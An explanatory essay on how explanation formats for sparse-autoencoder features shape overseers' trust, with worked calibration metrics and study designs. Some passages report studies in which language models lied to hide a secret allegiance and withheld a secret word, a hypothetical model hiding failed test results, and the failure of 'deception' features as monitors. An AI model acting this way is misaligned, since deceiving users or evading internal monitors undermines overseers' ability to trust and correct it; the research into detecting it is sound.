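# How explanation formats affect human trust in readings of AI model internals

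## Model features, their explanations and calibrated trust

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model, rather than what it outputs. A language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a series of layers, and ends with a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but they are not labeled with meanings. Researchers therefore write explanations of particular parts of the model, mostly in ordinary language. An *overseer* is someone who must decide how far to rely on such an explanation, for instance when choosing whether to open an investigation or release the model.

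Only some of these explanations are sound, and an overseer can rarely check more than a few. The overseer has to judge the rest by how they are presented, whether as a two-word phrase, a page of examples or a number. The format therefore very likely affects which explanations people believe.

### Features and activations

A *feature* is a unit or direction inside a model whose strength on a given input researchers can measure. That strength is the feature's *activation*. A layer's activation is the full list of numbers the model computes there. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict the presence of a concept and causally influence it. The looser definition is more useful here because whether a feature has any causal influence is one of the things an overseer needs to find out.

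Most neurons, the individual entries in a layer's list, are poor candidates for features because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

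The usual account of why this happens is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A network has use for more features than it has neurons, so it makes them share. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Let one neuron carry two features, and let its value be the first minus the second. It reads +1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The scheme breaks down only when both are present and cancel out. If each turns up independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000. Sharing costs the network almost nothing so long as the features are rare. (A shortage of room is not the only cause, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two features with a direction each, in a space of two neurons, will both show up in both neurons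 if their directions happen to lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes.)

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery, a network that engineers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Write x for the list of numbers at some layer. The SAE first computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Ax + a), where ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, and then tries to rebuild the original as x̂ = Bf + b. In the standard version, training adjusts A, a, B and b to make

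‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

as small as possible. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Each column of B is a direction in the model's activation space, and that direction is the feature; the matching entry of f is its activation. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way. Current SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144, of which fewer than 1% are active on any one input, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a tool for finding faults in feature explanations. The results are tidier than neurons but not always tidy. Kim and colleagues needed a category for SAE features that activate on a jumble of examples with no common pattern.

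### How a feature gets its explanation

Training an SAE yields a numbered list of unnamed directions, or features. To name one by hand, a researcher looks at text that activates it and guesses what the passages share. In examples from Kim and colleagues, a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" presumably relates to mathematics, and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" presumably relates to misspellings. People can do this for about a hundred features, but for a hundred thousand, researchers use a language model, called the *explainer*.

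*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) follows the routine without human judgement at any stage, although it studies signals that pass between positions in a text rather than SAE features. The researchers ran their model over the first 10,000 sequences of the Pile, a large public text collection, and recorded where each signal was strong. For each signal, they gave a language model the 40 highest-scoring examples and asked for one concise description. To test the description, they mixed the 20 strongest examples with 20 random ones and asked a language model to judge whether the description explained each one.

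An explanation depends heavily on which passages the explainer sees. A hypothetical feature activates on 1,000 passages in a text collection. Of these, 620 concern hiding information from someone, 250 concern surprise parties and gifts, and 130 concern passwords and encryption. The 20 passages that activate it most strongly are all among the 620. An explainer given those 20 will reasonably write something like "hiding information from someone". The test with 20 strong passages and 20 random ones will then give this description a nearly perfect score, since all the strong passages fit it and few random ones will. Even though every step went as planned, the description is misleading because it leaves out the other 380 passages.

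The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts Anthropic's link between one feature and the Golden Gate Bridge at very high activations, but argues that a feature should not be equated with its highest-activating examples. Sampling passages at random can also give unstable results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) had language models explain and score the same features repeatedly on two models, with a fresh random draw of passages each time. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-explained features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

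### Four claims in one phrase

An overseer could read "hiding information from someone" as any of four claims about the invented feature, and these claims need very different evidence.

The most modest interpretation is that the feature fires on passages about hiding information. To support this claim, researchers should examine passages from the feature's whole activation range, not only the top, as well as passages that don't activate it. The most informative inactive passages are *near misses*, which resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. In the invented example, 62% of the activating passages are about hiding information. Whether that is enough depends on how the overseer wants to use the interpretation.

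A stronger reading is that the feature fires on nearly all passages about hiding information. The 1,000 passages are no evidence for this, because the researchers picked them for activating the feature. To test it, they would have to collect passages about hiding information without looking at the feature, then count how many activate it. The 620 might be nearly every such passage in the collection, or one in fifty. The second possibility is realistic for SAEs because of *feature absorption*, in which a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which some other feature activates instead. Anyone who treats an inactive feature as a sign that the concept is absent is relying on the stronger reading, usually without having tested it.

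Another claim is that the feature changes what the model outputs. Testing this requires intervening on the feature, not just reading passages, because, as Shi and colleagues note, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested 100 features per layer in each of two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On a passage that strongly activated the feature, they set its activation to zero, left the rest of the computation alone, and measured how far the model's score moved for the token most closely tied to that feature. They did the same with a comparison feature of equal size that was active at the same spot. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature of interest moved the score further. The median shift ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.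 Liu and Deng had chosen features whose weights already pointed to a coherent group of tokens, so one should not expect such clean results from features in general.

Finally, an overseer may take the phrase to mean that the model believes it is hiding something, or intends to. The pipeline provides very little evidence for this reading. The passages in a text collection are other people's writing, and if a feature activates while the model processes a spy novel, that shows sensitivity to a subject, which is far from showing that the model has a plan. Activation while the model itself is acting would be better evidence, but Barez and colleagues warn that even a detector of deceptive reasoning may be raising a false alarm until targeted interventions show otherwise, and that explaining why the model deceives takes further work. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about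 refusal in *Position*, which argues for stricter causal language in the field. Predicting from a layer's activations that a model will refuse a request shows that the information is there, and inducing refusal by altering those activations shows an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. To establish intention, one would want at least an account that predicts the model's behaviour in new situations and outperforms more mundane explanations, such as "the conversation is about secrets", though even this might not be enough.

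Researchers do not always keep such claims apart in their papers. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder. The steps, from lowest to highest, are observation (A goes with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). They graded each claim's method and wording separately, counting "predicts" as observation, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "represents" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid grades, 53.5% were worded as a stronger kind of claim than the method supported, 41.1% by one step and 12.4% by two. This overstatement was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

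That figure is less precise than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, graded the claims under human oversight, and when it graded them again through an automated procedure, it found a gap in only 41.9%. Seven language models agreed only moderately about the wording grades. The grading treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and when the researchers excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the share fell to 47.0%. They also ask readers not to cite the study as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable, since it measures what a hasty reader could take from the wording. That is the right thing to measure here, because a four-word label leaves every reader in the position of a hasty one.

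### Trust in the explanation and trust in the model

Engineers encountered misplaced reliance in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures names that are still used. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, and *disuse* is neglect or underuse of it. They also used *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people left working beside the machine. They observed that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers did not consider how rare the alarming condition is. Similarly, an overseer who investigates three activations of a feature labeled "hiding information from someone" and finds that each concerned a birthday party will probably not investigate a fourth.

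Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust and reliance can occur separately. For example, an overseer may trust an explanation but have no time to use it, or doubt it but act on it anyway to meet a deadline.

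Lee and See call trust well *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds what the automation can do. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before they ran aground. Trust can also fall short, as it did among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See call this distrust, but *undertrust* is a better word here because people should distrust a bad explanation. People who overtrust an explanation rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, and people who undertrust it rely on it less. For explanations, calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, however it is measured.

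A person can be well calibrated and still lack *discrimination*, the ability to tell sound explanations from unsound ones. If 70% of the labels in a batch are sound, someone who is 70% sure of every label is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which labels are unsound.

Lee and See also describe the *functional specificity* of trust, which is the degree to which a person's trust tracks the abilities of particular parts of a system rather than attaching to the system as a whole. For model internals, the most important distinction is between trust in the explanation and trust in the model. Suppose an overseer learns that a certain feature activates when a model withholds failed test results from its user, and that switching the feature off stops the withholding. This is good evidence, so she should trust the explanation and therefore trust the model less. A reassuring but false explanation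 leads people to trust the model more than they should. If researchers ask people only whether they trust "the system", they will confuse the two kinds of trust, and an explanation format that raises trust in the model may do harm.

### Four formats

The invented feature can be explained to an overseer in four formats. A *label* is a word, phrase or sentence that describes what the feature responds to, in this case "hiding information from someone". An *example list* shows inputs with the feature's activation on each. If it stops at the 20 strongest passages, it will include no surprise parties. *Weighted alternatives* are several possible meanings, each with a probability or share, such as hiding information (62%), surprise parties and gifts (25%), and passwords and encryption (13%). A *simulation score* measures how closely the feature's real activations match those that a language model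 predicts from the explanation alone. No published study appears to have shown people the same features in all four formats, so most of the evidence about the formats is indirect, and a fair part of it comes from tests on language models rather than people.

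## Testing whether a format calibrates trust

To test whether a format leads people to trust the right explanations, researchers have to record what people believe after reading an explanation and independently establish whether the explanation is sound. Ratings of trust, satisfaction or clarity measure only what people believe.

### Why ratings do not settle the matter

In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method in which a computer proposes which settings to try next. They saw explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language, and filled in a trust questionnaire. Trust scores were higher with every format than with no explanation, and did not differ detectably between formats (p = .26). This increase is an improvement only if the system deserved more trust than people had been giving it. If the explanations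 had been nonsense, the same increase would have been a failure, and the questionnaire could not have shown the difference.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into explanations, so they knew which ones were wrong. Their 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. A heatmap was meant to mark that stretch. Some participants got heatmaps in exactly the right place, while others got heatmaps shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the heatmap covered the stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback. They got 69% right with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% overlap and 52.5% with 55% overlap, where guessing would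 have given 50%. Yet 40% of participants with 70% overlap and 37% with 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps.

Among people with fully correct heatmaps, ratings of the explanation correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). Among people whose heatmaps contained errors, the correlations were mostly close to zero. The analysis was exploratory, and heatmaps on curves differ greatly from phrases about features. But overseers need a measure that works when some explanations are wrong, and ratings seem not to, so they are a poor choice. Ratings are still worth collecting because people may not read a format they dislike.

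### Predicting what the feature will do

A better test makes people use the explanation. A participant reads an explanation of a feature, then estimates the probability that the feature fires on each of several new passages. The researchers compare these estimates with the measured activations. Baer and colleagues call this kind of task forward simulation, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) likewise treats an explanation as a tool for predicting activations.

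Suppose the participant reads the label "hiding information from someone" for the invented feature. The new passages concern an accountant shredding invoices, friends planning a surprise party and an employee resetting a password. If she trusts the label fully, she might put the chance that the feature fires at 95%, 40% and 10%. The feature fires on all three, so she was badly wrong about the password, and the researchers can see this without asking whether she trusts the label. The researchers should also tell every participant how often the feature fires across the test passages. If she doubts the label, she should move her answers towards that rate, and how far she moves them measures her doubt.

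The researchers should also ask her how probable it is that the explanation is sound, because an overseer acts on that judgement. They need to define "sound" before the study begins. They could call an explanation sound if someone applying it literally would classify at least 80% of held-out passages correctly, when half of the passages activate the feature and half do not. The invented label covers 62% of the activating passages, so if it wrongly took in 2% of the others, it would be correct on exactly 80% overall. It would pass, but it would fail if the threshold were slightly higher. A label that passes is sound only as a description of what the feature fires on. Testing a claim about the feature's influence on the model would require participants to predict what happens when someone switches the feature off.

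Participants have to give their confidence as probabilities, or nobody can check whether it matches their accuracy. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had people predict which images activate a unit and recorded their confidence on a three-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a seven-point scale, and its participants averaged 5.80 to 5.86 when an AI's advice was correct and 5.59 to 5.76 when it was not. The gap is small but statistically detectable. These scores can't show whether 5.7 was too confident, because nobody had defined how often a person who answers 6 should be right.

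The prediction task also has weaknesses. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted at least 80% of decisions from fully correct heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without learning the rule, or may have been unable to put it into words. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn about stand-in tasks as well as ratings, and predicting activations is a stand-in task. An overseer has to accept an explanation, reject it or ask for more evidence, so a good study would include that decision too.

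### Scoring the answers

In a hypothetical batch of 100 explanations, 60 are sound. Four overseers state the probability that each explanation is sound. Ana always says 90%, and Ben always says 60%. Chloe says 80% for 60 of the explanations, of which 48 are sound, and 30% for the other 40, of which 12 are sound. Dev sorts the explanations into the same two groups as Chloe, but says 99% for the first group and 90% for the second.

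A *calibration curve* plots the share of explanations that turned out to be sound against stated confidence. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. Ben's single point, at 60% confidence and 60% sound, is on it. Ana's point, at 90% confidence and 60% sound, is far below it, which indicates overtrust. Both of Chloe's points are on the diagonal, and both of Dev's are below it.

The *Brier score* puts a number on the errors. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome,

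B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the overseer gave to explanation i, and oᵢ is 1 if the explanation is sound and 0 if it is not. Lower is better.

- Ana: (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.33
- Ben: (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24
- Chloe: (48 × 0.2² + 12 × 0.8² + 12 × 0.7² + 28 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.18

Ben is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which explanations are unsound. To see why Chloe does better, group the explanations by stated confidence. Let an overseer give confidence pₖ to nₖ explanations, of which a share sₖ are sound, and let s be the share that are sound in the whole batch. Then

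B = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − sₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(sₖ − s)² + s(1 − s)

The left-hand sum is the penalty for miscalibration, and the middle sum is the reward for sorting the explanations into groups that really differ. The remaining term depends only on the batch, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Ben's penalty and reward are both zero, so his score is 0.24. Ana's penalty is 0.09. Chloe's penalty is zero and her reward is 0.06.

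*Discrimination* needs its own measure because a Brier score mixes it with calibration. It can be measured by how often the overseer gives a randomly chosen sound explanation a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsound one, counting ties as half. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The last measure is the share of accepted explanations that are wrong. Overseers should see it next to the number of sound explanations rejected, because anyone can avoid accepting wrong explanations by rejecting everything. The table assumes that each overseer accepts any explanation they think is more likely sound than not.

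| Overseer | Brier score | Discrimination | Accepted explanations that are wrong | Sound explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.33 | 0.50 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 60 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0.50 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 60 |
| Chloe | 0.18 | 0.75 | 12 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Dev | 0.35 | 0.75 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 60 |

Dev ranks the explanations as well as Chloe does but has the worst Brier score of the four. He would still pass the test in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which checked whether people trusted good models more than bad ones. Its researchers chose this test because they thought it practically impossible to verify that trust matches trustworthiness. The test measures only discrimination, so a format could pass it while leaving people far too sure of everything.

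Whether Ana and Ben look equally bad, as they do in the accepted column, depends on the cut-off. Suppose that acting on an unsound explanation does three times as much harm as acting on a sound one does good. Then an explanation is worth accepting only if it is more than 75% likely to be sound. If each accepted explanation counts as 1 when sound and −3 when unsound, Ben accepts nothing and scores 0. Chloe accepts 60, of which 48 are sound, and scores 48 − 3 × 12 = 12. Ana accepts all 100, of which 60 are sound, and scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60.

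### Existing comparisons

Nobody appears to have run such a test on people with all four formats.

The closest experiment used a language model as the reader. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features from two image models on four photograph collections (two of birds, one of cars, and the more general ImageNet). GPT-5.6-Terra saw an explanation of a feature and two held-out images with similar content but very different activations, and had to pick the image with the higher activation. It was right 59 to 74% of the time with a written description, depending on the collection and the image model. It did better in all eight settings, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points, when strongly activating images replaced the description, even though it had written the descriptions from such images. Adding images with low activation raised accuracy by another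 1.7 to 6.9 points.

So some information gets lost when an explainer compresses examples into a phrase, at least when the examples are images and the reader is GPT-5.6-Terra. The experiment did not test whether people would trust the phrase too much, because GPT-5.6-Terra did not state its confidence and Gu and colleagues did not plant any wrong explanations for it to catch. A person may also tire of studying examples long before a language model's accuracy would suffer.

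*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also used a language model in place of people. Qwen3-14B judged whether another model was toxic after receiving descriptions of between one and five of its features. It is unclear how well a language model substitutes for people. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 predictions about activations, covering 30 SAE features, and GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time. The scores derived from the human and machine predictions correlated at only 0.74. If the features were inactive on most of the test inputs, two readers who usually answered "no" would agree very often, however they interpreted the explanations. Even perfect agreement about activations would not show that people are as confident as the model, or as easily misled.

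Some experiments have people read SAE features, but they don't compare explanation formats. Participants in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spent 30 minutes freely exploring features in a dashboard. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) started with 21 people, who wrote explanations for two image features from five strongly activating images each and then predicted activations on ten more. The two features took them 25 minutes on average, which suggests why nobody has run a larger study comparing formats.

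### Designing the comparison

To run this test, researchers would choose one set of features and prepare every feature in all four formats from the same passages. A simulation score is meaningless without an explanation, so the score format has to be a label plus its score. Comparing this format with the label alone shows the effect of the score. No participant should see the same feature twice, because what she learned from its example list would help her with its label. Researchers can avoid this by rotating the formats across groups, so that one group sees feature A as a label and feature B as an example list, another sees A as an example list and B as weighted alternatives, and so on.

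Some participants should get no explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) included a control in which people saw the same example data without explanations. It also warned against explanations that give away the answer. In this test, a list of examples would give away the answer if it contained near copies of the test passages.

The test depends on planted errors that look as convincing as accurate explanations. Baer and colleagues moved their heatmaps but kept the colours and smoothness the same. A planted label should likewise be as fluent and specific as the sound ones, and could be borrowed from another feature on a neighbouring subject. Errors are harder to plant in example lists because the activations are real measurements, but a list can still mislead by omission, as the 20 strongest passages of the invented feature do. A study should therefore include lists with misleading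 gaps as well as lists borrowed from other features. For the score format, the worst case is a high score on a bad label, which researchers can produce without falsifying anything by computing the score on the strongest passages alone.

The share of test passages that activate the feature affects how often a reader's "yes" answers are right. Suppose she correctly says "yes" to 90% of activating passages and wrongly says "yes" to 5% of the rest. If half of the passages activate the feature, 95% of her "yes" answers are right. If 1% do, which is still more than for a typical SAE feature, only 15% are right. Participants can't read the thousands of inactive passages needed to reproduce the realistic rate, so researchers have to oversample active passages and weight the results back afterwards. The share of sound explanations matters in the same way. Chloe rated four-fifths of the sound explanations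 and three-tenths of the unsound ones 80% likely to be sound. If 30 of 100 explanations were sound instead of 60, and she sorted them as before, only 53% of those she rated 80% likely would be sound. A format that calibrates people in the laboratory may therefore fail to do so on a batch with fewer sound explanations.

The test passages must also include near misses and range well beyond the most strongly activating passages. Perhaps the most common test of an explanation, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, is to show raters highly activating inputs and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. A description as broad as "a passage of English text" would therefore score very well.

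A label takes two seconds to read, while twenty passages take minutes. If participants can read for as long as they like, the example list may do better simply because they spend more time on it. Giving them equal time per feature shows which format an overseer with limited time should look at. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used practice rounds and occasional attention checks, which help keep the effects of unfamiliarity and boredom from being mistaken for a difference between formats.

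Participants should also earn more for being accurate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI diagnoses of skin lesions, paid a bonus for accurate estimates of prediction quality, which rewards neither trust nor distrust as such. The Brier score makes a convenient payment rule. If someone believes an explanation is sound with probability p but reports q, her expected penalty is

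p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q = p. She does best by reporting what she believes.

Then there is the number of participants. To detect a difference δ between two groups whose scores have standard deviation σ, each group needs about

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

people, where z₁ depends on the tolerated rate of false alarms and z₂ on the desired chance of detecting a real difference. Baer and colleagues assumed σ = 0.173 and recruited about 50 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8.6 points. The actual standard deviation among people with fully correct heatmaps was 0.237, because some learned the task and others stayed near chance. Their comparison of 85% with 100% overlap, a difference of 6.6 points, came out inconclusive.

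Comparing four formats means testing six pairs. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each pair is allowed a sixth of that, so z₁ = 2.64. An 80% chance of detection gives z₂ = 0.84. With σ = 0.237 and a difference of 5 points, n is about 545 people per format, or 2,180 in total. Rotation requires far fewer people because each person's scores can be compared across formats. If people's scores in two formats correlate at 0.5, about 270 people in total would be enough, provided that each reads enough features in every format.

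The features in a study are also a sample, and recruiting more people does not make up for testing too few features. Suppose the gap between two formats varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting an average gap of 5 points then takes about (3.48 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 194 features, however many people take part. A large but not unreasonable study, in which 270 people read 16 features each, would give every feature about 22 readings, or five or six per format.

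### Finding out cheaply which explanations are sound

All of these scores require an answer key, which is expensive to make for 194 features in several formats. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced a cheaper way to make one for images in a 2025 paper and revised it in the later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026). They aim to measure the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept across all the images in a collection. For 50,000 images, paying raters to mark where the concept appears would cost about $600 per description.

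Oikarinen and colleagues first reduce the number of images they need. Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of a few hundred images may contain no examples of the concept being tested. They use SigLIP, a model that takes little compute, to estimate which images contain the concept. They then sample each image with probability roughly proportional to |a · c|, where a is the neuron's activation and c is SigLIP's estimate, both standardised to have an average of zero. They spread a fifth of the sampling probability evenly across all images in case SigLIP's estimates are wrong. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weight each image by its chance of selection under random sampling divided by its chance under the guided method. They reach the same accuracy with about 13 times fewer images.

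They also save on raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Majority voting treats two votes out of three as a "yes". But suppose the concept appears in 5% of images. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is present after two votes for and one against is

(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

Even three votes out of three raise the probability only to 0.66. The researchers use these probabilities in place of the votes, and can start from SigLIP's guess for each image instead of a flat 5%. This cuts the ratings needed per image about threefold. Together, the two savings cut the cost by a factor of about 40, so scoring 1,000 descriptions, with 180 images each and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000.

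The raters marked images and never said whether they trusted a description, so the experiment is not evidence about trust. It does suggest what a realistic batch looks like. The best of the five explanation methods averaged a correlation of only about 0.2, for ordinary neurons in image models. (SAE features may be easier to describe.)

A key made this way also contains errors. Oikarinen and colleagues expected their estimated correlations to be off by about 20%, enough to misclassify a borderline explanation. They advise using SigLIP alone with fewer than 100 ratings per description, combining it with raters between 100 and 1,000, and using raters alone above that. How much guided sampling helps also depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images, guided sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% where SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly. Where SigLIP did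 little better than chance, the error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%. A model like SigLIP will probably find "hiding information from someone" harder to detect than a lizard, so guided sampling may well help least with the features that overseers care most about.

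## Giving a feature a single label

The main advantage of labels is that people can search and sort them. Someone who wants to know whether a model has features about tax law can search a list of labels for "tax" and find candidates in seconds. The same search would take weeks with example lists. Google's PAIR research group used labels to map the 16,384 features of an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. An algorithm grouped the features, a language model named the groups, and many turned out to concern programming. Labels also give researchers a name for a feature in a report, where a serial number would mean nothing to most readers. A rough label is good enough for these purposes, because following up a bad search result takes only a few minutes.

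The trouble starts when an overseer treats the label as a finding. Suppose a website shortens the invented feature's label to one word and shows this card:

> Layer 20, feature 4117
> Deception

The card leaves out the 130 passages about passwords and encryption, which aren't about deception. It's unclear whether it leaves out the 250 about surprise parties and gifts, since the guests do deceive the person being surprised. Some of the other 620 may not fit either. For example, a doctor who keeps a diagnosis from a patient's family is hiding information but hardly deceiving anyone. Depending on the reader, the label covers anywhere from well under 620 to 870 of the 1,000 passages. Readers also can't tell from the card whether the feature fires on flattery or counterfeit handbags, which are deceptive too.

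### Early tests on neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and score each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored 0.8 or more, the top 0.6%. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of these words and phrases. Huang and colleagues also searched a large text collection for words on which the neuron fired, and only 50% of those words fit the explanation. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on a mention of Wednesday but not on a mention of Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

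Such explanations got high scores because GPT-4's scores came from only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so an explanation that is half wrong will nearly always get a perfect score.

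They also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. For example, they took a prompt about one country's capital, replaced the activations of chosen neurons with those from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the model now named the other country's capital. Choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for explanations about numbers, so these labels mostly wouldn't have helped an engineer decide which neurons to edit. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better.

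Later work has found similar errors in the labels of SAE features, even though SAE features are easier to describe than neurons and explainers have improved since 2023.

### Labels that are too broad

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own explanations with those on Neuronpedia, a public website that publishes machine-written labels for features. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature fired only on "can't", not on "won't" or "don't". Another label read, in part, "mentions of multithreading synchronization", and that feature did fire on locks in Python, C++ and Java code. Nobody had checked whether it also fired on ordinary locks, and it did not fire on a sentence about a man locking a door.

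SAGE finds these limits by experiment. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and drafts four explanations. It then writes new text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Han and colleagues tried this on 120 features from three models. When a language model wrote new text from Neuronpedia's labels, the success score averaged 0.30, against 0.59 for SAGE's explanations. The gap was smaller for predicting activations on existing text, where Neuronpedia's labels averaged 0.64 and SAGE's explanations 0.71. SAGE had an advantage in the first comparison because it refines its explanations with a similar test. Still, 0.30 is low, and a reader who saw only the prediction results would not know that the labels did so poorly on new text.

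A label can also name a concept when the feature responds to words that usually accompany that concept. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning than on other text. The researchers inserted words typical of reasoning into text that contained no reasoning, and had a language model construct counterexamples. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for genuine reasoning.

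Labels about deception have a mixed record. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues had language models play a game in which the other players demand to know the model's secret allegiance, and an honest answer probably loses. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Of the features expected to fire, only one, labeled "secrecy in interactions", did so reliably. The samples were small, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the results preliminary.

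Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success, but they defined deception very differently. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden, then asked for the word and counted a refusal as deception. Turning down two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Turning down other pairs of supposed deception features did so in 45.8% of such cases on average. So these two features probably help the model keep a secret. But a customer-service model that protects a password on its operator's instructions is doing its job, and an overseer who saw "deception" on the card would probably imagine something worse.

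### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analyzed 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in two models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

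McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. To pick one feature out of N = 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. If nₐ features share label a, then someone who knows the label still lacks, on average,

Σ (nₐ/N) · log₂ nₐ ≈ 2.85 bits

where the sum runs over all the labels. This is as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

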